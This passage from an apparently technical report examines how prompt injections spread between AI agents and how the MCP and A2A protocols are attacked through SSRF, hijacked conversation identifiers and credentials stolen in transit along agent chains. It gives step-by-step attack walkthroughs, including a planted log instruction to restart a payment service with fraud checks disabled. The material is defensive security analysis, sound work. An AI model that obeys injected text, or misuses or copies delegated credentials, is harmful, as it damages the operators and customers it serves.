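Few operators seem to use the sandbox, the protection that worked. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, and none had it turned on. Of the 36 files that were backups of real set-ups, 29 restricted who could log in to the agent. These files are not a random sample, but they suggest that even people who think about security tend to protect the login and leave the agent's memory unprotected.

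Zha and Wang propose finer controls, in which software labels text from outside and keeps the label when the agent saves or summarises that text. Configuration files stay sealed, free-form summaries can't enter trusted memory, and an agent that has just read outside text temporarily loses access to high-risk actions. They prove that an infection can't complete its cycle under these rules. The proof depends on software that keeps the labels accurate, which is hard when a model rewrites the text. A label would also normally be lost when a message crosses to another company, so the shop should treat everything that arrives over A2A as outside text, whoever sent it.

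A classifier can check each memory before the agent saves it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that looked for instructions from anyone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory produced by the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. At that rate, an assistant would lose a noticeable number of genuine user preferences unless someone reviewed what the classifier blocked.

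Prevention matters because cleaning up is difficult. In one of the 30-assistant runs, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Resetting an assistant's memory would not have helped for long, since the document was still in circulation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers and finds little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad piece of stored information. Most of the work it reviews tests whether a defence blocks an attack at the time, but not whether the attack comes back.

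### Limits on contacts and human approval

A limit on fan-out caps the number of peers an agent can contact in a given period, which lowers k. In the illustrative model, cutting the number of peers from 40 to 8 ends the spread, but only because the chance of infection per contact is low. At the 63% success rate in *AgentWorm*, two contacts would give an R of 1.26, so a company would have to limit each agent to one. A limit on contacts is therefore most useful alongside defences that lower p and q.

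Studies that measured the spread of injected instructions found that it depends only partly on which agents are connected. In *Mind Viruses*, spread fell when the infected agent could reach only one other. An and colleagues found that spread could differ greatly between systems with similar connections, depending on the agents' roles. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening the most widely shared documents first, since a few of them cause much of the spread.

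A low limit would do the shop little harm if its orchestrator normally works with three or four suppliers. The same limit would defeat much of the purpose of a purchasing agent that collects quotes from fifty suppliers. That agent could instead send each supplier the same fixed request and keep their answers out of its later messages, which lowers q without reducing the number of contacts.

Human approval can interrupt both a relay and self-copying text. It works best for a few clear events, such as a restart of the payment service, a change to the agent's configuration, or a first message to an unknown address. If the engineer must also approve routine steps, she may start to approve them without checking. Zhang and colleagues found a report from one OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then weakened the approval setting. In another report, choosing "Always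 Allow" for one harmless command also allowed a program that can run any command.

An approval request can also be part of the attack. If it shows only the specialist's summary, the engineer will read the attacker's reasoning restated in professional language. The request should show the exact action, the source of the advice, and measurements the shop collected itself.

### Whether stronger models reduce the problem

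There is good evidence that training can lower p. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an internal model trained to find successful prompt injections. OpenAI then used the model's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

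If the chance of infection per contact were 0.05%, an infected agent would have to contact 2,000 peers to infect one other on average (R = 1). But text from another agent usually counts as an indirect injection, because the model reads it while working on a task. OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several tests of indirect injection. A 3% failure rate would lower the threshold to about 33 peers. Both rates are averages over many attacks, but self-copying text spreads the particular wording that worked, so its success rate may be higher.

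Attackers can use better models too. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also practised on a simulation of a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and then attacked the live agent, which cut the price of an expensive item, ordered a new one to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

The experiments on propagation suggest that stronger models make an attack more expensive but not impossible. *Share-Borne AI Virus* took 4,002 test jobs to develop an attack that spread between assistants based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Its search against Grok 4.6 ended after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its resistance. In the paired meetings of *Mind Viruses*, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread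 the planted actions, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). According to CBINEWS, OpenAI has since added self-copying text to the attacks it uses in training, so later models may resist such text better. The shop can choose a resistant model for its own orchestrator, but it cannot choose the specialist's model.

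### Measuring how easily an agent spreads text

A company can estimate how much its own agent contributes to R. In a test environment, an engineer puts a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a certain code word in the next message, into the kinds of material the agent normally reads. She records how often the agent follows the instruction, how often the code word appears in messages to other agents, and whether it is in the agent's memory after a restart. The test should include peer messages, files and tool results, because *AgentWorm* found large differences between routes.

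The number of trials limits what such a test can prove. If the code word never gets through in 300 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 40 peers, that rate would give an R of up to 0.4, so self-copying text would probably die out. The result applies only to the wording she tried, and a determined attacker will try many others. She should repeat the test whenever the model, the memory settings or the add-ons change.

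## Securing handovers between protocols and shared conversations

Injected text can do harm even if no second model follows it, because agents also pass web addresses and identifiers to ordinary software, which acts on them without interpreting them. In the checkout example, the specialist's model might copy an address from the shop's error log into a tool that downloads web pages. Another customer of the specialist might send a message labelled with the identifier of the shop's conversation. Both requests can come from an authenticated sender, so identity checks don't stop them.

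### How server-side request forgery works

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a confused-deputy attack on a network. The attacker supplies an address, and a server sends a request to it, possibly from behind a firewall that keeps the attacker out.

Suppose the shop runs an MCP server with a tool that fetches web pages. The model supplies an address as an argument, and the server sends a request to that address and returns the response to the model. If the address belongs to an internal administration page, the request comes from inside the company's network, and the page may be accessible without a password. The attacker doesn't need to log in to the MCP server, because a planted sentence can influence which address the model supplies.

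*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, lists the main targets: internal services, programs that accept connections only from their own machine, and the metadata service of a cloud provider. A cloud machine can get its access credentials from the metadata service, so an attacker who reaches that service may gain the machine's rights.

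A list of forbidden addresses gives little protection if the server compares it only with the text the agent supplied. In DNS rebinding, the attacker controls a domain name that leads to a harmless public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. An allowed site can also redirect the server to another address. The server therefore has to check the numerical address at the moment it connects, and again after every redirect.

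### Five repairs and the idea of protocol pivoting

Mohiuddin reported server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in MCP servers to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, all of which have since fixed them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against a list of allowed domains, while the other fetched any address. The bank had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform fetched addresses that other people had supplied. Weaviate's fix restricts some settings to Google's hosts.

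Most of these details come from Mohiuddin himself, although Google's public record credits him with finding the Google flaw. He says five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

Mohiuddin connects these flaws to what he calls protocol pivoting. His May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), defines this as an attack that gains access through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gives the attacker abilities that only another protocol offers. For example, a planted instruction could make the specialist fetch an internal page over MCP and pass the contents over A2A to an agent that trusts it. Someone who monitored only one of the protocols would see half of the attack.

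Each of the five repairs concerns a flaw in one MCP server. Such a flaw could be the first step in an attack of this kind, but the repairs are not evidence of complete attacks. Syed's draft leaves movement between protocols to later analysis, and Mohiuddin had tried the scanner it describes only on test servers built to contain such flaws. The draft also goes too far in stating that MCP has no binding security requirements, since MCP's authorization rules contain several.

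### The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and web services. Its documentation page *HTTP* shows how an operator sets a fixed base address and any login details for the general web component. The agent can then supply a path, the part of the address after the domain name.

A request can reach an unintended system even when the agent doesn't choose the domain. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-14540, reports that the toolbox neither restricted redirects nor checked the IP address it was about to contact. A crafted path could trigger a redirect on the configured site, and the toolbox would follow it to an internal system or to any external one.

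Google's 21 May release notes for version 1.3.0 had already listed a fix that stopped crafted paths from escaping the base address (Google, 2026). The fix covered only the text of the address, so redirects still got through.

The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Version 1.5.0, released on 18 June, added a guard that checks numerical addresses and resists DNS rebinding, according to the security vendor IONIX's page *CVE-2026-14540*. Operators can now allow or block address ranges and decide whether the toolbox may contact private networks. The public record appeared six weeks after the fix and listed no known exploitation.

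Google rated the severity 8.0 out of 10. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), repeats Google's score and gives no independent rating. The score covers harm to the toolbox but not to the systems it can reach. Attackers use SSRF mainly to reach other systems, so a company should judge the risk by what its own server can contact.

A second flaw in the toolbox affected a tool that pages through health records. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) rates the flaw at 8.4. The tool accepted a complete address for the next page and attached an access token to the request, whatever the destination. An attacker who supplied their own address would receive the token. Blocking internal addresses would not have prevented this, because the attacker's server could be on the public internet. The tool should have sent the token only to the health-record service.

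### Design flaw or careless programming

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all make the same mistake. He sees the five repairs as confirmation. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* instead describes SSRF in MCP as one of the "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging", and Akamai's *How to Prevent Command Injection and SQL Injection Attacks over MCP* also treats it as a known web flaw that keeps recurring.

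The prediction came true, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because careless programming would also produce the same flaw in unrelated teams' code. The five repairs don't show how common the flaw is without the number of servers Mohiuddin examined. A better test would compare MCP servers with ordinary web services that fetch addresses.

JPMorgan's case looks like carelessness, since its server had the right check in one tool but not in the other. Programming libraries contribute to the problem because many follow redirects automatically. *fix(security): disable automatic redirects in http_request tool (#624)* turned off automatic redirects in another agent program, which had been checking only the first address.

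Agents make the mistake easier to overlook. A web programmer usually knows that strangers can fill in an address field, but the developer of an MCP server may expect arguments only from the company's own agent. The consequences can also be worse. According to the TROOPERS conference talk *Breaking the Control Plane*, MCP servers often run with production credentials and network access, but companies rarely analyse the threats to them as they would for other infrastructure.

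*Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) makes the broader structural argument that every bridge between two agent protocols creates a boundary whose security no existing framework examines. This argument is most convincing where a protocol itself has one party contact an address that the other supplies, as in A2A notifications and MCP logins. A specification could require a check in each case.

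### Notification addresses in A2A

An A2A client can register an address for notifications without proving that it controls it. Svix, which publishes a guide to these notifications, points out that a malicious client can therefore direct an agent's requests to someone else's server.

If the address is inside the specialist's own network, the notification becomes a server-side request forgery (SSRF). If it belongs to an outside company, the specialist may send that company details of the task or burden its server with unwanted traffic. Lotfi and colleagues therefore classify the gap as a threat to both confidentiality and availability.

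The library *a2a-protocol-server 0.5.0* rejects private addresses, which protects the specialist's network but not an outside company. To protect both, the agent can also send a random value to each new address and start notifications only after the client returns it.

Agent Cards create a similar problem for clients. amit-raut reported that version 0.3.25 of A2A's Python toolkit sent requests to whatever address a card contained, and rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10. In *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*, the GitHub user ishymko later proposed shared checks for card and notification addresses.

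### The September 2026 flaw in MCP's Python software

When an MCP client needs to log in, the MCP server specifies which authorization server to use. Affected versions of MCP's official Python software did not always check this information, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). A malicious MCP server could name an authorization server run by the attacker, or name the genuine one but give the attacker's address for the step in which the client sends its credentials.

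The client would then send the attacker its long-lived secret, a login code, and the one-time value meant to make a stolen code useless. The attacker could use these to get a valid token from the genuine service. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test.

A user would see only the genuine login page. The identifier check that MCP added in July would probably also pass if the malicious server had named the genuine service, because that service issued the code. Clients that log in without a person need no approval, and the flaw's severity is 7.5 for them and 6.5 for interactive logins.

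In versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, the client works out which login service it expects before it fetches any details. But for two types of automated login, the maintainers warn that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", the setting that names the expected service. Version 1.30.0 displays a warning about this, but Python hides it by default. Companies also need to clear stored client registrations once. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should replace its secret and revoke its tokens.

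*MCP Security Research* describes a related client-side SSRF flaw in both the Python and TypeScript software. A malicious server could refuse a request and include any address in its refusal, and the client would fetch that address, even if it belonged to a system on the user's own network.

### Joining another client's conversation

A context identifier is also a value that one party supplies and another acts on, but it points to stored text instead of a network address. The specialist's history of each conversation may include preferences, past approvals and business data.

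A2A lets a client start a new task in an existing conversation by sending the context identifier without a task identifier. Lotfi and colleagues describe how another client can use this feature to enter the shop's conversation:

1. The other client logs in to the specialist with its own valid account.
2. It sends a message with the shop's context identifier and no task identifier.
3. The specialist's server checks only that the two identifiers are consistent. With no task identifier there is nothing to conflict, so the server opens a new task in the shop's conversation.
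4. The specialist's model uses the shop's history to answer, and the server sends the answer to the other client.

The answer can leak the shop's data, for instance if the other client asks for a summary of the incident so far. The message also stays in the history and can affect later work. If the client falsely claims in it that the engineer has approved a restart, the specialist may treat the restart as approved the next time the shop writes. The other client can also return and add more false statements.

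The attacker does have to know the identifier. Long random identifiers are hard to guess, but A2A allows servers to accept identifiers that clients choose, and a client might choose something predictable such as an incident number. Even a random identifier can end up in logs, support requests or messages to other agents, so a server shouldn't treat it as a password.

Lotfi and colleagues propose binding each conversation to its creator. When a conversation starts, the server stores the authenticated client as its owner. Before loading any history for a later message, the server checks that the sender is the owner or a participant the owner has approved, and returns an authorization error if not. Developers can add this check now, whether or not A2A's general rule on "other resources" already requires it.

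The server should record a stable account, not a token, as the owner of a conversation, because tokens expire. If all the shop's employees use one account, the ownership check keeps out other companies but doesn't stop employees from opening each other's conversations. Similarly, if the specialist uses one account at a third company for all its customers, the third company would see the same owner for all their conversations, and the specialist would have to keep each customer's conversations separate itself.

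Binding also doesn't remove harmful text that the owner brings in. If the shop's agent sends the planted log entry to the specialist, the message passes the ownership check and the entry becomes part of the history.

### Checks and log entries for each handover

The log entries in the table should leave out tokens and other secrets.

| Handover | Check before acting | What to log | Sign of failure |
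|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gives a tool an address | Check the numerical address on connection and after each redirect | Tool call, host, numerical address and redirects | A request to an internal or metadata address |
| A tool attaches a credential | Send it only to the service it belongs to | Name of the credential and destination | A destination that the credential was not meant for |
| A client uses an Agent Card's address | Compare it with the approved domain | Address in the card and address contacted | A different domain or a private address |
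| A client registers a notification address | Test whether the client controls it, and check the numerical address at each delivery | Client, address and test result | A failed test, or several clients naming the same unrelated host |
| An MCP server names a login service | Compare it with the service configured in advance | Expected service, named service and address for credentials | Any mismatch |
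| A message names an existing conversation | Compare the sender with the owner and approved participants | Sender, owner, context identifier and decision | A mismatch, especially if one sender tries many identifiers |
| An MCP result goes into an A2A message | Treat addresses and identifiers in the result as untrusted | The MCP call and the A2A task that used its result | Internal data in a message to another company |

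A tool's own checks can fail, as they did at Google, so Syed's draft also recommends limiting outbound traffic with controls outside the application. Stacklok's *Network isolation* describes one such control, a proxy that lets an MCP server's web traffic reach only chosen destinations. The proxy's log can also show where a redirect led when the tool recorded only the address the agent supplied.

A refusal should include enough detail for an engineer to act on. The address guard in Cullis, a proxy for MCP servers, reports the host name, its IP address and the rule that blocked the connection. If the destination is a legitimate internal server, the engineer can allow that one host by name. Allowing all private addresses would also unblock the connection but would remove most of the protection.

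A log without refusals may mean a check isn't running. To test this, the engineer can set up a harmless internal page and ask the tool to fetch it through a redirect from an allowed site. She can also create two test accounts and have one try to join the other's conversation. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

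## Delegating authority along a chain of agents

A credential can reach the wrong agent even if every address and identifier in the exchange is correct. In A2A, each agent can identify only its immediate caller. When an agent several hops away requests a credential, the request passes up the chain without identifying the agent that made it, so the person at the top may give access to an agent she has never heard of.

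### How a credential request loses its origin

Lotfi and colleagues call this multi-hop identity loss. Suppose the specialist in the checkout example is malicious and passes part of the diagnosis to a third company's log-analysis agent. The attack then takes seven steps.

1. The engineer logs in to the shop's orchestrator and asks it to fix the checkout.
2. The orchestrator sends the task to the specialist and logs in as itself. A2A messages don't carry the engineer's identity, so the specialist never receives it.
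3. The specialist delegates the log analysis to the third agent, again under its own name.
4. The third agent needs access to the shop's cloud account. It pauses its task and asks for a credential.
5. The specialist pauses its own task and passes the request to the orchestrator, which passes it to the engineer. Nothing in the request identifies the third agent or shows how many agents are involved.
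6. The engineer sees a request that seems to come from her own orchestrator. She gets a credential from the cloud provider, which also can't see which agent will use it, and sends it down the chain.
7. The specialist copies the credential on the way past and can use it for other purposes until it expires.

The specialist could invent the third agent, and neither the orchestrator nor the engineer could tell. A2A requires protection for credentials obtained this way, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody can deliver a credential only to the agent that needs it if the protocol doesn't identify that agent.

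Lotfi and colleagues propose that the request carry a signed record of the original principal and of every agent it has passed through. The resulting credential would work at only one named service, and only for an agent that can prove it holds a particular private key, so the specialist's copy would be useless. They want these rules in A2A itself or in a standard extension.

### What A2A's authorization request leaves undefined

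The pause in step 4 is the task state AUTH_REQUIRED. According to AGNTCY, an agent enters this state when it lacks a token or when a destructive action needs a person's approval. If the agent's caller is working on a task for someone else, the caller can pause that task too. In the checkout example, the orchestrator's task pauses after the specialist's, and the request to approve the restart reaches the engineer.

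A2A does not define what the engineer's answer means. The project's working draft leaves the permission's scope, format, lifetime and revocation to the agent's own software, the issuer of the credential or an extension. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission, and it must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the software, issuer or extension provides for that. If the engineer replies only "approved", one agent might restart the service once while another treats her reply as covering every restart until the task ends.

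Another gap comes earlier in the exchange, because an A2A message has no field for the operation that the caller wants. The receiving agent has to infer it from the text. Policy software that blocks MCP calls by tool name has nothing comparable to check when the orchestrator sends a message to the specialist. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the action and the service in advance. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may already do, because otherwise a caller could gain authority by declaring it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

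AGNTCY's software can hold a tool call and ask a person to approve it. The prompt appears on the person's device and shows the caller, the agent it is calling and the tool. This approval has a short time limit and covers one hop, whereas an A2A pause can last much longer and cross several companies. AGNTCY has not yet connected the two.

Some work on an answer has started. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026), a vendor's article from April, recommends verifiable credentials for authorization during a task. In May, the A2A Project opened a repository for an extension on the same subject, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026). The project labels the extension experimental and warns that later versions may break software built on it.

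### Five ways to pass authority on

The simplest method is to forward the engineer's own token. The final service then receives a valid token for the engineer, with no sign that an agent sent it, and every agent along the way can do whatever the token allows. Tokens that work at only one service limit the damage, and MCP clients have had to request such tokens since June 2025.

Giving the agent its own standing account keeps the engineer's token out of the chain, but the final service can then identify only the agent, not the person it is working for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds this limit in the access controls of the large cloud platforms. An agent that serves many employees also needs the combined rights of all of them, which makes it an attractive target for confused deputy attacks.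 AGNTCY's software limits what such accounts can do by checking every call against a list of permitted tools, and a change to the list can take effect at the next call. However, the same list applies to every task the agent works on.

OAuth token exchange replaces one token with another at each hop. The orchestrator presents the engineer's token to an authorization server and receives a new one that names the engineer as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor, in the "act" field. When the specialist exchanges that token, the server can record the chain by putting the specialist in the "act" field and nesting the orchestrator in a second "act" field inside it.

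Papers proposing newer tokens disagree about whether an exchanged token records the original chain. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) says it doesn't, while *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the nested fields as a way to represent the chain. *HDP* is right about the format, but a server can leave out the earlier actors. Only the server signs the record, so it doesn't prove that each agent agreed to its part. Under the standard, services should also base access decisions on the current actor alone and treat the earlier ones as information.

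Transaction tokens suit chains inside one organisation. They carry a description of the original request and its principal from service to service, and no service can alter it. Prakash objects that they have no rules for narrowing authority and don't cover organisations without a shared authorization server. That is a competitor's assessment, but AGNTCY also describes them as a tool for a single trust domain. They could help the shop track the engineer's request through its own systems, but not through the specialist's.

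An agent can delegate authority with an append-only capability token by adding a signed block that narrows what the next agent may do. It doesn't need to contact an authorization server, and the final service can check the whole chain. This is the most promising method for delegation between companies, but it is also the least established.

| Method | What the final service sees | Who can narrow the authority | Use between companies |
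|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded user token | The user only | Nobody after issue | Dangerous |
| Standing account | The agent only | The account's administrator | Possible, but hides the user |
| Token exchange | The user, the current agent and possibly earlier agents | The authorization server | Needs servers that trust each other |
| Transaction token | The user and the original request | No agent along the way, by Prakash's account | Not designed for it |
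| Append-only capability token | The signer of the root block and every recorded hop | Each agent that passes it on | Possible if the final service supports the format |

A better record of the delegation chain doesn't make the permission more precise. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth permission such as "files.read" doesn't limit the purpose, the set of documents, the recipients or the number of uses. A later standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token list a particular action and resource, but someone still has to translate an instruction like "fix it if that is safe" into such a list.

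### How AIP narrows authority at each hop

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is Prakash's design for capability tokens that work over both MCP and A2A. A token for a chain of agents contains up to three kinds of block.

- **Root.** The person or system that starts the chain signs this block. It lists the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, the maximum number of delegations and an expiry time.
- **Delegation.** An agent that passes work on signs this block. It names both agents, lists the permissions for the recipient and gives a reason for the handover.
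- **Completion.** The agent that did the work can add this block to record the cost, the status and a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the result.

In Prakash's worked example, a root block allows the use of a search tool and an email tool, up to $5 of spending and three delegations, and it expires after 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a block that limits a research agent to the search tool and $1. When the research agent calls the search server, the server looks up the root signer's public key, verifies every signature and evaluates all the blocks together.

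The central check is attenuation, the rule that an agent can pass on only the authority it received, or less. If Aᵢ is the set of actions that block i permits, every delegation must satisfy

Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ

which means that every action in the new block must already be in the one before it. The spending ceiling and the expiry time must not increase either. In the example, the set containing only "search" is a subset of the set containing "search" and "email", so the delegation passes. If the research agent tried to give a helper the email tool, the server would reject the token, even though the root block permitted email, because the research agent never received it.

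The spending ceiling applies to each token separately, so an orchestrator with a $5 permission could give ten agents $1 each, and all ten tokens would pass verification. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that manages the agents. AIP also has little protection against a thief who uses a copied token before it expires, so it relies on the encrypted connection and on token lifetimes of less than an hour.

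### How HDP, SentinelAgent and InterSAGE differ

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) is mainly a record. Its token identifies the person who gave the authorization and describes the purpose in ordinary language. Each agent adds an entry with a signature that covers all earlier entries, so removing or changing an entry invalidates the signatures after it. A service can check the record offline, but HDP does not test whether an action fits the stated purpose.

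Version 0.1 of HDP signs every entry with the issuer's key, so a signature proves that someone with that key recorded the handover, but not that the named agent took part. The scheme is also awkward to run across companies, because either all the agents share the issuer's private key, and any of them could forge entries, or each agent has to ask the issuer to sign. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

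In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), agents can't sign their own tokens, so each one must ask a central service before it delegates. The service checks that the delegated permissions don't exceed the delegating agent's own (attenuation) and compares the new subtask with the user's original goal. A proxy then allows only the calls listed for that permission, and a separate check restricts the type of output. In Patil's example, an agent with permission to read benefit records tries to send data to an outside address, and the proxy blocks the call. The agent then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, which the output check blocks because the permission allows only record data, summaries and counts.

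The central service runs ordinary software, so it doesn't follow instructions hidden in the text it checks. It is also a single point of failure, and Patil acknowledges that none of the guarantees hold if an attacker takes it over. The shop and the specialist would first have to agree on who runs the service.

In Zou and colleagues' InterSAGE, delegation creates a new identity. A parent agent asks a protected component, which holds its private key, to create a child agent with a subset of the parent's capabilities. The child must belong to the same tenant (customer or organisation) as its parent and can't outlive the parent's credential. The chain has a maximum length, and revoking the parent also revokes all its descendants.

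The shop's orchestrator therefore couldn't create a child identity for the specialist. Instead, the two agents would open a session limited to the capabilities that both already have. Since the specialist has no right to restart the shop's payment service, the session wouldn't include that right, and the orchestrator would have to perform the restart itself.

### What the tests measured

| Scheme | Attack tests | Result | Added delay |
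|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | 600 attempts, 100 of each of six types | All rejected | 2.35 ms in a delegation that took 2,749 ms |
| HDP | None | None | Under 2 ms to verify ten hops |
| SentinelAgent | 150 attacks and 366 harmless scenarios | All attacks detected, no false alarms | About 20 ms per step |
| InterSAGE | None | None | Not measured |

The designers either tested their own schemes or did not test them. The delays look negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. But Prakash measured AIP on a single machine, with only ten runs that included a language model. A service that receives a token from an unfamiliar company may also need to fetch that company's public key over the internet, which would add to the delay.

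AIP's perfect score mostly shows that the software applies its rules correctly. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six attack types, including forged and expired tokens. The other two, delegating beyond the permitted depth and leaving the reason for a handover blank, break rules that ordinary signed tokens don't have, and an agent can satisfy the rule about reasons by writing anything. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little, because a signature check gives the same result every time.

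Patil built both the SentinelAgent benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges designing each attack so that at least one of the three main checks could catch it. The list of permitted calls stopped 130 of the 150 attacks, and the output check stopped the other 20. No attacks succeeded in further tests with altered web addresses, unusual request methods and live language-model agents. These results are reasonable evidence that the fixed lists are hard to get around, but no outside team has attacked them yet.

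The check that compares a subtask with the original goal did much worse. It uses a language classifier, and on its own it caught only 20 of the 150 attacks. Further training on 190 examples of government delegations raised its detection rate from 1.7% to 88.3% in cross-validation, where each model is tested only on examples it did not train on. Patil lists the 88.3% beside the benchmark results, but it can't be a benchmark result, since no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage.

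### Where the internet drafts stand

OAuth token exchange, published in 2020, is the only format for recording a delegation chain that is a published IETF standard. The others are research proposals or Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it is valid for at most six months unless a new version replaces it, as IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) notes. That draft, from February, adds delegation chains and requirements for human oversight to OAuth. HDP became an Internet-Draft in March, as an individual submission that no working group had adopted.

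IETF's June draft, *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), adds an explicit list of delegations to token exchange, with optional signatures from the agents that delegate. This would remedy the main weakness of the nested "act" fields. IETF's July draft, *AAP* (2026), proposes a wider system for granting, delegating and revoking permissions alongside A2A and MCP. It keeps secrets out of the text that the agent's model reads, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal them. It is unrelated to the February draft with the same abbreviation.

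IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) describes seven parts of the problem of delegating between organisations. It uses "relying party" to mean the organisation that receives a request and must decide whether to honour authority that originated elsewhere. Any third company the specialist hires is a relying party. A common solution seems some way off, since people were still setting out the problem in August.

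Transaction tokens are further along, because the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted them. Another IETF draft, on authentication and authorization for agents, distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that an agent obtains for itself. A company can ask its suppliers for token exchange today. It should treat support for any of the drafts as an extra, and check whether the draft version a product implements is still current.

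### The restart as a token

AGNTCY has published a sample permission for a restart almost identical to the one in the checkout example, though its software doesn't yet issue such tokens. The table adapts that permission, adding a limit on hops like AIP's, a rule about settings and a limit of one use. In this version, the engineer has agreed that the specialist may carry out the restart.

| Question | Content of the token |
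|---|---|
| Who signed it? | The shop's authorization server |
| Who approved it? | The engineer |
| Who may use it? | The specialist, if it proves that it holds its private key |
| Which agents passed it on? | The orchestrator, then the specialist |
| Which action? | One restart, with the current settings unchanged |
| Which service? | The payment service, through the shop's deployment server |
| Which task? | The specialist's paused task, by its identifier |
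| How many further hops? | None |
| What expiry? | 14:52, thirty minutes after the specialist paused |

When the specialist calls the deployment server, the server checks the signature with the shop's public key, then the expiry time, the specialist's proof that it holds its key, the action and the service. The server also needs a list of used tokens, or the specialist could restart the service repeatedly until 14:52.

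The task identifier is harder to enforce because the specialist reaches the deployment server over MCP, and the server has no access to the state of A2A tasks. If the engineer cancels the task at 14:30, the token will still appear valid unless the server checks with the orchestrator or the authorization server that the task is open. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem, in which a permission can outlast the work that justified it, as authorization decay. Without such a check, the identifier is useful only for record-keeping.

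Now suppose the specialist tries to widen the permission by adding a block that passes the token to a third company's agent and lists two actions, "restart" and "change settings". The deployment server rejects the token because the new list is not a subset of the one the specialist received, which contained only "restart". Even if the list were valid, the server would reject the token because it allows no further hops. The specialist can't delete the restrictions, because the shop's signature covers them, and it can't write a new token, because the server accepts only tokens that start with the shop's signature.

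The rule about settings stops the attack planted in the shop's error log, an instruction to restart with the fraud checks switched off. Without that rule, the attack might succeed with a valid token, because many restart tools accept settings as part of the call, and a permission that listed only "restart" would allow any of those settings. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the details of a call, such as its recipient, amount or file path, as well as the choice of tool.

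An engineer can test all this on a copy of the deployment server by presenting the token after it expires, from an agent with a different key, at a different service, a second time, and after the task has ended. The server should refuse every attempt. Prakash's six attacks would be good additional tests. None of this helps if the real server ignores tokens, which may be common. A 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, cited by Prakash, found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

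A person who receives a request for a credential through a chain of agents should refuse it if it doesn't identify the agent that will use the credential, the action and the service. They should then ask the orchestrator's operator to find out where the request came from. If they grant access, they should send the credential directly to the agent that will use it, not through the agents in between.

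### What a valid token proves

A more careful attacker would instead plant a request in the log for an ordinary restart at the busiest hour of the day. The specialist's model follows the request and reports that stalled connections are slowing the checkout and that a restart will clear them. The engineer approves, the authorization server issues the token, and the specialist restarts the service once, with its settings unchanged, before 14:52. Every check passes because the token allows exactly this action. Customers lose the payments they were making, and the checkout remains as slow as before.

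A valid token proves that the shop's server granted this permission and that no agent widened it on the way, but not that the specialist's judgement was sound or that no attacker had steered the specialist. According to Prakash, a token can't prevent misuse within the granted scope. Dalugoda acknowledges that records have a related problem, because an injected instruction can lead a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry with a misleading description of what it is doing.

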